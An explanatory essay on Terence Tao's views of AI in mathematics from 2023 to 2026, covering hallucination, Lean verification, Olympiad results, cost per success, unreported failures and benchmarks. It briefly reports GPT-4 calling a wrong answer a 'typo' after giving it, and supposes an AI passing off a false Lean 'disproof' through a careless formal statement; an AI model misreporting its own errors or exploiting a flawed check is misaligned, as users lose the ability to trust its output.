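# Terence Tao on AI hype, reliability and how to judge AI tools

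## First hopes and first warnings, 2023 to early 2025

Terence Tao is an Australian-born mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in part for his proof with Ben Green that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. His view of AI carries weight because he can judge answers at the frontier of several fields, and because he took up the technology early, uses it heavily and urges colleagues to try it. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* recounts that Tao told a panel in 2014 that mathematicians would one day work in groups of hundreds while computers checked the results, and that the other speakers reacted with disbelief.

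Since 2023 Tao has also warned against overstating what AI can do. He argues that people must check its output, that it suits tasks where its errors are easy to catch, and that cost, success rate and usefulness are better measures of a tool than headline results. His early verdicts on particular models are now out of date, since the best systems made mistakes in simple arithmetic in 2023 and AI solved major open problems in 2026.

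### Basic concepts

At a December 2024 event, transcribed in OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), Tao said that if one step in a 100-step proof is wrong, the whole proof can fail. This makes proofs difficult for a tool that is only right most of the time. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

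A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers prompts in ordinary language, mathematics or code. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Tao (2024) explains in *Machine assisted proof* that an LLM predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a string of text, adds it to the string and predicts again. A model trained on enough text produces coherent and sometimes creative output, but that output may have no connection to the truth, a fault usually called "hallucination".

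A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in its own precise language. Translating an ordinary proof into that language is called formalization, and the mechanical check is called formal verification. Formalization takes a lot of work because Lean requires such precision. Tao began learning Lean in October 2023 and took nearly a month to formalize a ten-page proof of his own. Hartnett reports that the hard parts were easy to formalize but the simple ones were not. For example, Tao had to find a lemma stating that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, which any reader would accept without one. A formally verified proof is almost certainly correct, though there is a small chance that the checker contains a bug or that the formal statement differs subtly from the one the mathematician had in mind.

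Discussions of AI and mathematics often refer to two sets of problems. One comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Its problems are hard, but they already have solutions, which are short enough to find in a few hours. Tao won a bronze medal there at the age of ten and a gold two years later. The other set is the Erdős problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed over his career and which are collected in a public database. They range from easy to very hard, and many were still open when AI developers took an interest in them.

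### Vague input, persuasive output

Three months after GPT-4 came out, Tao (2023) set out why people would misjudge such tools in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*. He wrote the essay, unpaid, for a collection that Microsoft published. He argued that decades of using ordinary software had taught people that a program needs exact, carefully formatted input and gives dependable output in return. They had also come to expect that the human makes the important decisions and the program carries them out.

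Tao found that GPT-4 coped very well with sloppy input. He had begun by writing his prompts as precisely as computer code, and his results improved once he stopped and "simply threw lots of raw text at the AI". When he pasted in the opening pages of a recent paper, he got half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on it. In research mathematics, however, GPT-4's output often read like an expert's answer but turned out, on close inspection, to be nonsense.

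Experts have a particular reason to worry about this. Mathematicians can usually recognize a hopeless argument by its style, so they do not read every doubtful manuscript in full. Tao wrote that he relied on such signals to "smell out" bad work. They were of little use with LLM text, and only line-by-line reading could show whether an argument had any substance. The tool made mathematical prose almost effortless to produce but removed the reader's quickest way of rejecting it, and most of Tao's later advice about checking follows from that imbalance.

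Tao still saw some value in the output, because even the nonsense tended to include relevant ideas. In one trial, he asked GPT-4 how to calculate the chance that a sum of many independent random quantities lands far from its expected value. The answer is Cramér's theorem. For the average of *n* independent draws from one distribution, the chance of exceeding a level *a* above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−*n*·I(*a*)), where *X* is a single draw and I(*a*) is the largest value, over all *t*, of *ta* − log E(e^(*tX*)). The term log E(e^(*tX*)) is the logarithmic moment generating function. GPT-4 missed the theorem and produced false mathematics, but it did mention this function.

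Another time Tao wanted to prove an identity in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. GPT-4 listed methods he had already considered, some generic advice, and one standard technique he had overlooked, generating functions. That technique solved the problem fairly quickly. Tao added that the same list would probably have been of little use to a novice, who could not have told the good suggestion from the rest.

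The 2023 essay also contains an often-quoted forecast. Tao expected that "2026-level AI, when used properly," would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" and in many other fields. He qualified the date with "say" and made the forecast conditional on the AI working with tools such as formal proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software. He was therefore predicting what competent users could do with a combination of tools, not what a chatbot could do alone. In the same essay he expected "embarrassing mistakes" and "hasty decisions" along the way.

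Tao's predictions were more cautious than those of some people in the industry. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, the interviewer told him that Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy of Elon Musk's xAI expected mathematics to be "solved" within two or three years, meaning that machines would find proofs better than any human. Tao thought that was a little aggressive. He expected AI to become a useful co-pilot in about three years, able to fill in a step that its user believed but could not prove. He said that AI at the time had a "lousy success rate" at suggesting connections between fields, with perhaps one interesting suggestion in ten and the rest rubbish.

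Tao also remarked in that interview that mathematicians publish the proof that worked and leave out the attempts that failed. He was thinking of training data, since a model would learn a great deal from a record of how someone repairs a broken argument, and he imagined funders one day requiring users of powerful AI to log their failures. Leaving out failures also misleads anyone trying to judge a tool, because if it makes nine bad suggestions and one good one, only the good one is announced. This reporting bias became central to his case from 2025 on.

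### The test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Tao had access to a prototype and published the results of several experiments.

Tao began with the vaguely worded question about Cramér's theorem that GPT-4 had failed to answer. This time the model identified the theorem and gave a fully satisfactory answer.

Tao next gave the model a difficult problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. It could reach a correct and well-written solution, but only with a lot of prodding. It made some serious mistakes, and it did the routine steps but never found the clever ones. Tao described the exchange to Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, in an interview reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024). He already knew how to solve the problem and gave a hint, but the model did not use it and tried something that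 failed. When he explained this, it apologized, followed his route reasonably well, then got stuck and needed correcting again.

Tao's last task for o1 was to start deriving one form of the prime number theorem from another. The theorem describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. He wanted only a plan, with the intermediate results stated in Lean and their proofs left for later. The model broke the problem up sensibly, but its code contained several errors, which Tao blamed on a lack of up-to-date information about Lean in its training.

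He wrote that the experience resembled advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", a description that Willison (2024) quoted within days. Earlier models, he said, had been closer to an actually incompetent one. The phrase went viral, and Tao thought people had misread it. He told Wong that he had meant only a graduate student's work as a research assistant, filling in tedious computations. He also amended the post to say "static simulation" of a student, and apologized for suggesting that one could rank real students on a single scale of competence.

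The amendment matters in practice because an hour spent correcting a student improves their work for years. A model might change its approach when corrected and then revert to the old one, and in a new session the user had to start again. Correcting o1 therefore helped only with the problem at hand.

Tao thought a model could be of significant use in research once it reached the level of a *competent* graduate student. He said that might take only one or two further rounds of improvement, together with links to computer algebra software and proof assistants. His trial was small and informal, with one very expert user, and he acknowledged its limits. When o1 gave a perfect answer to a question from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, he pointed out that the page may have been in its training data. Still, his forecast was right in direction. *AI Is Ready for Primetime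 in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own site, reports Tao's verdict eighteen months later that AI in those fields now "saves more time than it wastes".

### Proof assistants as a filter

Tao gave his fullest early account of reliability in "Machine-Assisted Proof", which the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed in January 2025. He had finished a manuscript the previous June, before o1 existed, so its examples come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. They show that those models could succeed at a hard task and fail at an easy one. GPT-4 gave a complete and correct proof of a 2022 Olympiad problem that was not in its training data. But when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 120, then gave a step-by-step justification that arrived at the correct answer, 92. When questioned, it called the 120 a "typo".

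Tao's remedy was to pair each unreliable tool with one that strictly checks its output. An LLM can write its proof in Lean. If the proof contains an error, Lean returns a message and the model revises, repeating until the code passes or the user gives up. Tao describes a similar loop for finding examples in combinatorics. The model writes a program that builds a candidate, and a computer runs it, scores the result, and returns the score to the model to prompt a better guess. In both loops, the model's repeated mistakes do little harm because no human has to read the failed attempts.

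The weak point in 2024 was how much work formalization took. Tao estimated that a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as a correct informal one, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to bringing the ratio below one with AI's help. Large groups could already share the work. In late 2023, about 20 people formalized a 33-page proof by Tao and three co-authors in three weeks. Tao did not need to know the volunteers or read their contributions line by line, because Lean checked each piece.

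He said at the OpenAI event that LLMs inside the loop managed short proofs at roughly the level of undergraduate homework. AI did less well in his own project that autumn, which took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and tested, for every ordered pair, whether the first implies the second. That made about 22 million questions (4,694 × 4,693), and Tao had thought this ideal work for AI. Traditional brute-force computation settled perhaps 99% of them. The AI tools that participants tried could recover much of that easy portion, but Tao told OpenAI's audience that they "didn't really contribute to the hard core". The tools' overall success rate would have been high but misleading, because cheaper methods already did the same work.

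### Criticism from two directions

Some AI enthusiasts found all this far too timid. Szegedy said that Tao had seemed out of touch with what was coming, and by then he expected a superhuman AI mathematician in 2026. The end of 2024 gave them some encouragement. Tao had said that the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a new benchmark of unpublished problems by experts, would probably resist AI for several years. According to the forum post *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, OpenAI announced little more than a month after the benchmark's launch that its o3 model had solved 25% of the set, against about 2% for the best earlier model. This result does not strictly contradict Tao, because it covered the whole set and he was speaking of the hardest problems. Still, the jump showed the risk of assuming that AI's current weaknesses will last.

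The mathematician Michael Harris raises a different objection in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. He grants that Tao makes "a pretty good case" for the usefulness of the tools, but complains that Tao never mentions in the *Notices* article who is building them or why. Investors and government contracts sustain the technology industry, and in Harris's view the industry's agenda largely drives the development of AI. Tao writes that he sees no reason why some kinds of automation will not be achievable "as technology advances", as if, Harris says, the technology were a self-driving bulldozer. Harris also notes that Tao leaves out AI's energy use and other environmental harms.

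None of this undermines Tao's account of hallucination or of formal verification, and Harris acknowledges that Tao was aware of the problem. In a London lecture in July 2024, Tao had said that academics could not compete with private industry in building the largest models, and had suggested public funding for smaller ones that a laboratory could run itself. The omission still matters because Tao warns against hype, and his readers need to know that the companies selling AI systems choose which results to announce, as well as how often the systems make errors. Tao discussed those companies' incentives himself in 2026.

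## From medals to cost and success rates, July 2025 to mid-2026

### The Olympiad gold medals

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental LLM had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. OpenAI said that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better.

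Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, while Google worked with the Olympiad's own coordinators. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score. He also said the organization could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether humans had helped, according to the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. One of the event's graders wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claim of "officially graded" AI solutions was a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as going through official channels.

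Tao responded with a three-part thread on the social network Mastodon. He wrote that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool gets and on how its users report the results. People tend instead to treat capability as a "singular quantity", he said, so that a task is either within reach of current tools or not.

Tao asked readers to imagine the leader of a six-student national team changing the rules. The leader might give the students days for each question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks, the internet and proof assistants. The six might work on one problem together while the leader steered them away from dead ends. Or each might write a solution and the leader might submit only the best, quietly withdrawing the team if none was good enough. The students would still have produced every answer, but a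 team that sometimes missed bronze under normal conditions might now win gold reliably.

Choosing among several answers can by itself greatly raise the success rate. To take an example that is not Tao's, if each of the six students independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and the leader always recognizes a correct solution, the team has a correct solution to submit with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Riehl pointed out that AI models often work this way, generating several solutions and picking the strongest.

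Tao ended by saying he would not comment on self-reported competition results unless the developers had disclosed their methods in advance. He later added that he was not aiming this at any single result.

Some commenters on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, read the thread as denial. They complained that Tao was listing reasons why the comparison was unfair instead of asking what would follow now that AI could do competition mathematics. Most of the rule changes Tao listed also did not match OpenAI's account of its test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the objection more carefully in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*. He accepted that undisclosed conditions make a result hard to interpret, but argued that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of the help on Tao's list, so the details mattered mainly for comparing models.

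Other commenters replied that Tao wanted developers to fix and disclose the test conditions beforehand, so that the public would not hear only about the successes. This fits his earlier remark that nobody had set up a controlled competition for AI that year, and his hope for one the next. Tao did not deny that the medals showed LLMs could write five correct Olympiad proofs, but they did not show what the proofs had cost or how often the same systems would fail on another exam.

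In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI also argued that the medals revealed little about new abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The models' reliability did impress Epoch, since each had a single submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

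### Cost per success

Around 25 July, Tao wrote a second post describing an AI tool that uses $1,000 of computing on each attempt at an Olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time. A solution then costs $5,000 on average, but reporting only the successful attempts would make it look like $1,000.

Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *p* the success rate and *C* the average cost of reaching a first success. The user pays for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, it fails and the user must start again, so *C* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Solving for *C* gives *c*/*p*, which here is $1,000/0.2, or $5,000.

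This is only an average, and Tao noted that the variation around it is large. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, so about 11% of users would spend $10,000 without a success. The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. A tool might instead solve one-fifth of problems every time and never solve the rest. Its success rate across many problems would still be 20%, and trying each problem once would still cost $5,000 per success, but retrying a problem it had failed would never work.

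Tao added that the true cost is higher if checking the output is expensive. If each attempt costs *k* to check, the cost per success becomes (*c* + *k*)/*p*. For example, if an expert charges $300 to check each attempt (a figure that is not Tao's), the cost per success rises to $1,300/0.2, or $6,500. The increase is $1,500 rather than $300 because the expert has to read the failures too, which is one reason Tao prefers tasks where errors are easy to catch.

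Data Party THU's *AI’s Shift from Gold Medals to Cost‑Effective Quantitative Success* summarizes Tao as arguing that the total cost should also include highly paid experts who stand by in case a system needs help, even if they never step in. A company could therefore truthfully say that no human had intervened and still leave out a large expense.

### Cheap and expensive methods in one project

Tao used the Equational Theories Project, his 2024 study of which simple algebraic laws imply which others, to show how cheap and expensive tools can share the work. Data Party THU reports that roughly 90% of the 22 million implications were handled by very cheap brute force, 9% by medium-strength automated theorem provers (programs that search for proofs by mechanical rules), 0.9% with help from human experts, and 0.1% by humans working with expensive AI.

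*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), the project's own paper, gives more exact counts, though it sorts them differently. A multiplication table that obeys one law and breaks another shows that the first does not imply the second. The paper describes a search through all 4.3 billion or so tables with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time, or about a week on a single core. Just 524 of those tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, or 61.9% of the total. By the paper's totals, that is 98% of the 13,855,357 false implications, although the paper puts the share at 96.3%.

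Brute force then became impractical, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements. Participants turned to special families of tables, automated theorem provers and their own constructions. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed a delicate, custom construction. The hardest took several months to refute and formalize, and its Lean proof is more than 4,000 lines long.

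The 8,178,279 true implications also took much less work than proving each one separately, because only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed by chaining (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) or from a symmetry that reverses the order of every operation.

These counts support Tao's general point that methods that take little effort can settle most cases, but the percentages in the summary are rough at best. A tenth of one percent of 22 million is about 22,000, whereas only about one case in a million needed a construction of its own. The counts also show that an overall success rate can reveal little about how useful a program is. A program that found the 10,657 direct proofs would get credit for more than eight million implications. One that settled only the hardest two dozen would score about 0.0001%, even though it would have saved the participants months of work.

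### Failures that go unreported

Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, but few people publish their failures. On 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) called this reporting bias one of the biggest obstacles to judging AI tools. People and companies have little reason to announce that their tool made no progress on an open problem, and a post about a failure is less likely to go viral than one about a success.

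Tao recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who were recording both the successes and the failures of leading LLMs on open problems. He said their record showed a true success rate of only "a percentage point or two" on the Erdős problems. More than 600 of these problems were open, so a tool that tried them all could be expected to solve about 6 to 12.

Each of those solutions would settle a question that Erdős had posed and nobody was known to have answered. A dozen in a few months would look like rapid progress to someone who had not heard about the 588 or more failures. Tao accepted that the total was impressive, but the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems, and he did not think they meant that a typical Erdős problem was within reach. A second run of the same tool would probably not solve another dozen, because the easy problems would be gone.

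A separate experiment gave a similar figure. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, and it settled nine, or 2.5%. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them.

### A template for claims about AI

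By the summer of 2026, AI had begun to solve some famous problems, and the argument over what it could do had intensified. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Tao's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, offered a template for claims about AI's abilities. Each "some" in the template is a blank to fill in: at some point soon, some AI tools will be able to do some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate, and some level of correctness and quality.

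The claim that one tool will solve one research problem, given unlimited spending and constant help from experts, is much weaker than the claim that a cheap tool will solve most research problems unaided. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI "can do research mathematics". Tao complained that the public evidence usually omitted important details: the number of attempts, the computing used, the help from humans, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He also thought that people sometimes confused whether a claim was true with whether they wanted it to be.

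Tao cited as evidence the second batch of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems that they have solved but not published. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors from different fields supplied ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

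Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Tao put the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The table shows each system's number of passes, based on the editors' decisions, and its total cost divided by that number.

| System | Passing solutions | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
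| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The three university systems were "harnesses", programs that call an existing model repeatedly and have its answers checked and revised. One of them, ProofCouncil, submitted nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

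The figure of seven combines the results of all four systems, which makes them look somewhat better, as when the team leader submits only the best answer. The best single system solved six. Tao was one of the principal investigators of UCLA's harness, but his essay does not mention this connection to the test where it reports the result. The harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model and passed on the same five problems as that model did alone, at 41 times the cost.

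Of the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT solved four. The referees were impressed by ProofCouncil's novel approach to one of the extra two. *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives the cost per problem as about $350 for ProofCouncil and about $12 for ChatGPT, so the extra spending came to roughly $1,540 for each additional proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, quotes a figure of almost $1,000 in charges for a wrong answer, and the organizers' accounts show that ProofCouncil spent $951 on a problem that no system solved.

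These sums exclude the cost of the referees, who spent two days together at Harvard reading the solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that refereeing cost $500 per solution. ChatGPT's cost per success would then rise from $23 to $1,023 and ProofCouncil's from $531 to $1,281, shrinking the gap from more than twentyfold to about 25%. If refereeing cost more than about $1,000 per solution, ProofCouncil would be cheaper per success, because a smaller share of its solutions were wrong.

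The test was less strict about quality. The organizers told referees that a correct and comprehensible proof deserved at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Several passing solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and some of them didn't cite the paper.

The results also depend on the choice of problems and tools. Before the test, contributors had tried their problems on several public models, and none of those models solved any of the final ten, so the set was probably harder than an ordinary sample of short research problems. Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the organizers admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialized system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The organizers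 changed both the problems and the scoring for a third batch in October, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining that batch's results with these into one success rate.

Other researchers have since designed tests around the same complaints. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes its problems from a random sample of conjectures in recent papers, so nobody can choose the ones AI happens to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's lecture as a reason for their benchmark, released in September 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems database, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures from the 652 problems still open. Five models each had one attempt, with a limit of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

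The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. If GPT-6 Astra used its whole budget every time, it spent $20,400, or $10,200 per success. Its success rate is not comparable to the similar rate of one or two percent that Tao reported in January. The January successes were mostly on easy problems, while Bloom picked these 68 because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

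## Where errors are cheap to catch, July 2025 to spring 2026

### Builders and critics

A tool that often fails can still be useful if its user can spot the failures quickly. In late July 2025, days after his post on cost per success, Tao used a distinction from computer security to explain which jobs suit such a tool. A blue team builds and defends a system, and a red team looks for its flaws. Tao wrote that the blue team is more obviously necessary, but the red team is just as essential because insecure systems can do so much damage (opening of the post reprinted in a newsletter by the grugq, 2025).

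A blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest part. A house with a locked door and an open window is not secure, and the lock may even do harm by giving the owner a false sense of security. By contrast, each problem a red team finds adds to the value of its work. In *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, qsort quotes Tao as arguing that a report containing a serious vulnerability and a trivial one is more useful than a report containing only the serious one. Tao concluded that unreliable contributors may do more good as critics than as builders.

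An AI can be much less accurate when commenting on a draft than when writing a proof and still be more likely to help. In Lex Fridman's *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Tao imagined a 20-step proof in which an AI has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose, in an example that is not Tao's, that an AI makes 20 comments on a long draft, each with an independent 10% chance of pointing to a real flaw. The chance that at least one comment finds a real flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

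According to Tao, a blue team can use unreliable contributors if its red team is good enough to catch almost all their errors. Unreliable critics add value only if they supplement reliable ones, because replacing a careful reviewer with an erratic one leaves flaws undetected. Many proposed uses of AI, such as writing code, put it on the blue team, but Tao thought it might do better criticizing the work of human experts. He is quoted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, as saying that he used AI for feedback on his own arguments, code and slides, and on the post itself.

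He later gave the same advice, according to a column by the mathematician Ann Dooms in the newspaper *De Tijd*. In his view, people who let AI build something must be able to evaluate and refine the whole result themselves. He considered it safer for them to build it and use AI as the critic.

### Objections from programmers

Some programmers on Hacker News rejected the claim that a defence is only as strong as its weakest part. They said good defenders build several layers, so an intruder has to get through all of them, including the strongest. Others replied that a door and a window are alternative ways in, so an intruder can choose the weaker one. One described a company with sound login security whose outsourced help desk reset passwords for callers without checking who they were. Attackers got in that way, though another layer of defence detected them about three hours later.

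Most proofs have no second layer, since the conclusion depends on every step. Tao says in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* that this is why mathematicians have traditionally worked in small, high-trust groups. But Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a proof with a clear strategy can often survive a local mistake, because someone can repair it in the spirit of the original. The 12% above is therefore the chance of a flawless proof, and the chance of a repairable one may be much higher.

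The programmers also disagreed about how much harm bad criticism does. One was happy to let an LLM write software tests almost indiscriminately, since a wrong test is easy to delete. People who had maintained old code strongly disagreed. When a test fails, somebody has to find out whether the program or the test is wrong, and years later the reason for the test may be unclear. One commenter described a test that requests a web page and expects a particular status code. After a routine upgrade, the server redirects the request to the same page at a different address. Users see no difference, but the test fails and a programmer spends an afternoon on it. One team responded by deleting any AI-written test that no human had reviewed.

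Another commenter doubted that ordinary businesses would meet Tao's condition that AI tools supplement reliable people. Many have no red team, and they buy AI tools so they can pay fewer builders. Tao's advice assumes an organization that already cares about checking.

Even correct criticism creates work, because somebody has to deal with each finding. Tao argues that a trivial finding adds to a serious one. That holds if the reader has time for both, but for a maintainer with a long backlog, the trivial report may delay the serious one.

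### Which tasks suit an unreliable tool

The roles of builder and critic are only a rough guide, because some building tasks are also safe to give to AI. How much harm an error does and how easily the user can find it matter more.

| Task | Cost of an error | How the user can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | A wasted look-up, or a missed paper | Opening the cited paper exposes a false reference; a missed paper leaves no trace |
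| Plot | A misleading picture that takes minutes to redraw | Comparing it with known values |
| Trial calculation | A false lead | Redoing it by hand or testing it on examples |
| Key step in a proof | Possibly the whole proof | Expert reading line by line, or formal verification |
| Deployed code | Harm to users and long-term repair work | Tests and review, which can miss faults until an attack |

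AI literature search was useful to Tao even when it mostly failed. He told Fridman in June 2025 that when asked for relevant papers, an AI might list six: one that was relevant, one that was real but irrelevant, and four that did not exist. Six references are quick to check, but he found such lists most helpful when he already half-remembered the paper. By March 2026 the tools had improved greatly. In OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a transcript of an event at UCLA, he said AI literature search had surpassed traditional searches.

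He also used AI for plots and for lemmas he thought he could prove but did not want to work out by hand. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month, he said that a plot that once took hours now took minutes. The papers he was writing would have taken five times as long without AI, because they contained more pictures, code and numerical evidence. But AI would have saved little time on a plainer paper like those he wrote in 2020. He still did the hardest part with pen and paper.

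When the standard methods left a gap in an argument, AI could suggest ideas for filling it, but Tao often found that pursuing them "wastes more time than it saves". He still judged that spring that AI saved more time than it wasted in mathematics overall.

Programmers had told Tao that even when AI writes a working prototype, integrating it with other systems takes ongoing work. People who did not write the code may also lack the skills to maintain it.

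### Why bad proofs look good

Tao had warned in 2023 that the signals mathematicians use to recognize bad work fail on LLM text. His paper with Tanya Klowden, who studies art, explains those signals in more detail. Experienced readers form a first impression of a proof, its "smell", well before they check the steps. A good proof shows them why the result is true, which steps are hard and which are routine.

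First impressions are useful for judging people's work because an author who explains a strategy clearly has usually understood it, and one who makes elementary mistakes usually writes badly too. LLM developers, however, train their models to produce text that looks like a correct proof. Klowden and Tao say that a model can produce an argument that appears flawless but relies on a false claim, such as that all odd numbers are prime. Tao told Fridman that such errors are often subtle, but that once found they are "really stupid", of a kind no human would make.

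Mathematicians cannot easily stop judging papers by first impressions, because papers in some fields now run to more than a hundred pages. Klowden and Tao report that, except for the most important results, referees do not always check such papers line by line. Readers therefore already rely too much on first impressions as polished AI text arrives.

Tao thought AI lacked a similar sense while working on a problem. A mathematician who splits a problem in two can usually tell whether the parts are easier than the original, but AI models often could not, and kept pursuing the wrong approach. Tao noted that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, had acquired something like this sense for chess and Go positions, so he did not think it was permanently out of reach for AI.

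An honest statement of confidence would partly substitute for smell. In a February 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Tao complained that AI tools either give no useful indication of their confidence or present their answers as completely certain. He was happy for people or machines to propose something tentative as long as they flagged it as tentative.

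Suppose an AI writes 20 lemmas, two of them wrong. If it reliably marks four as doubtful, including the two wrong ones, an expert needs to read only those four. If it marks all 20 as certain, the expert has to read them all. Better calibration could therefore reduce the number of lemmas to check by 80% in this example without making any of them more accurate.

### Cleverness with a filter

In December 2025 Tao wrote that he doubted anything like genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of current tools. He proposed a weaker description, "artificial general cleverness", meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. The method might be random trial, brute force or a trick from the training data, and it might fail. It could still succeed often enough to be valuable if strict checking removed the bad results, and at a scale no individual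 human could match.

When most attempts fail, the strictness of the check matters a lot. Take 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 2%, about the best Tao had reported for Erdős problems, and suppose the check accepts all 20 correct answers. If it also accepts 10% of the 980 wrong ones, the user receives 118 answers, of which only 17% are right. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the user receives about 21 answers, of which 95% are right. This calculation is not Tao's, but it fits a rule he gave at the UCLA event in March 2026. According to OpenAI's transcript, he said that the amount of automation people can usefully apply before the output becomes "slop" is roughly proportionate to how strictly they verify it.

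Tao told Patel he thought AI tools did not build on earlier attempts as people do. Two people working on a problem try an idea, see why it fails, modify it and gradually learn what works. He compared AI tools to robots that can jump higher than any human but cannot grab a handhold and start the next jump from there.

This distinction is hard to test, since Tao admitted that intelligence is difficult to define. It is more useful as a guide to working with the tools of that time. A user who expects clever guesses will set up a way to check them before asking for any, and will not be surprised when most fail.

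### What a Lean certificate proves

Formal verification is the strictest check mathematics has. An AI solution to an Erdős problem might come with 3,000 lines of Lean, and nobody needs to read them to know that the conclusion follows. A human still has to check the formal statement of the theorem, which may be only a few lines long, and the definitions it uses.

Klowden and Tao show how this remaining check can fail, using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that if *n* is greater than 2, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. The usual wording assumes that the natural numbers start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0, so a careless translation allows *a* to be zero. Then *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1 is a counterexample, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. An AI could submit this as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean would correctly certify it, because the formal statement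 is false. The translation must also require *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero.

Everyone would notice this error because Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem is famous. But nobody knows the answer to an obscure open problem, so a disproof based on a similar slip could be mistaken for a discovery.

In February 2026, a day or so before the organizers of First Proof were due to reveal the solutions to their first ten problems, Tao wrote that he expected many claims of AI proofs, both trustworthy and dubious. He said that Lean can give extremely high confidence in a proof when people use it correctly, but warned that a certificate produced by AI without supervision from a Lean expert could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless".

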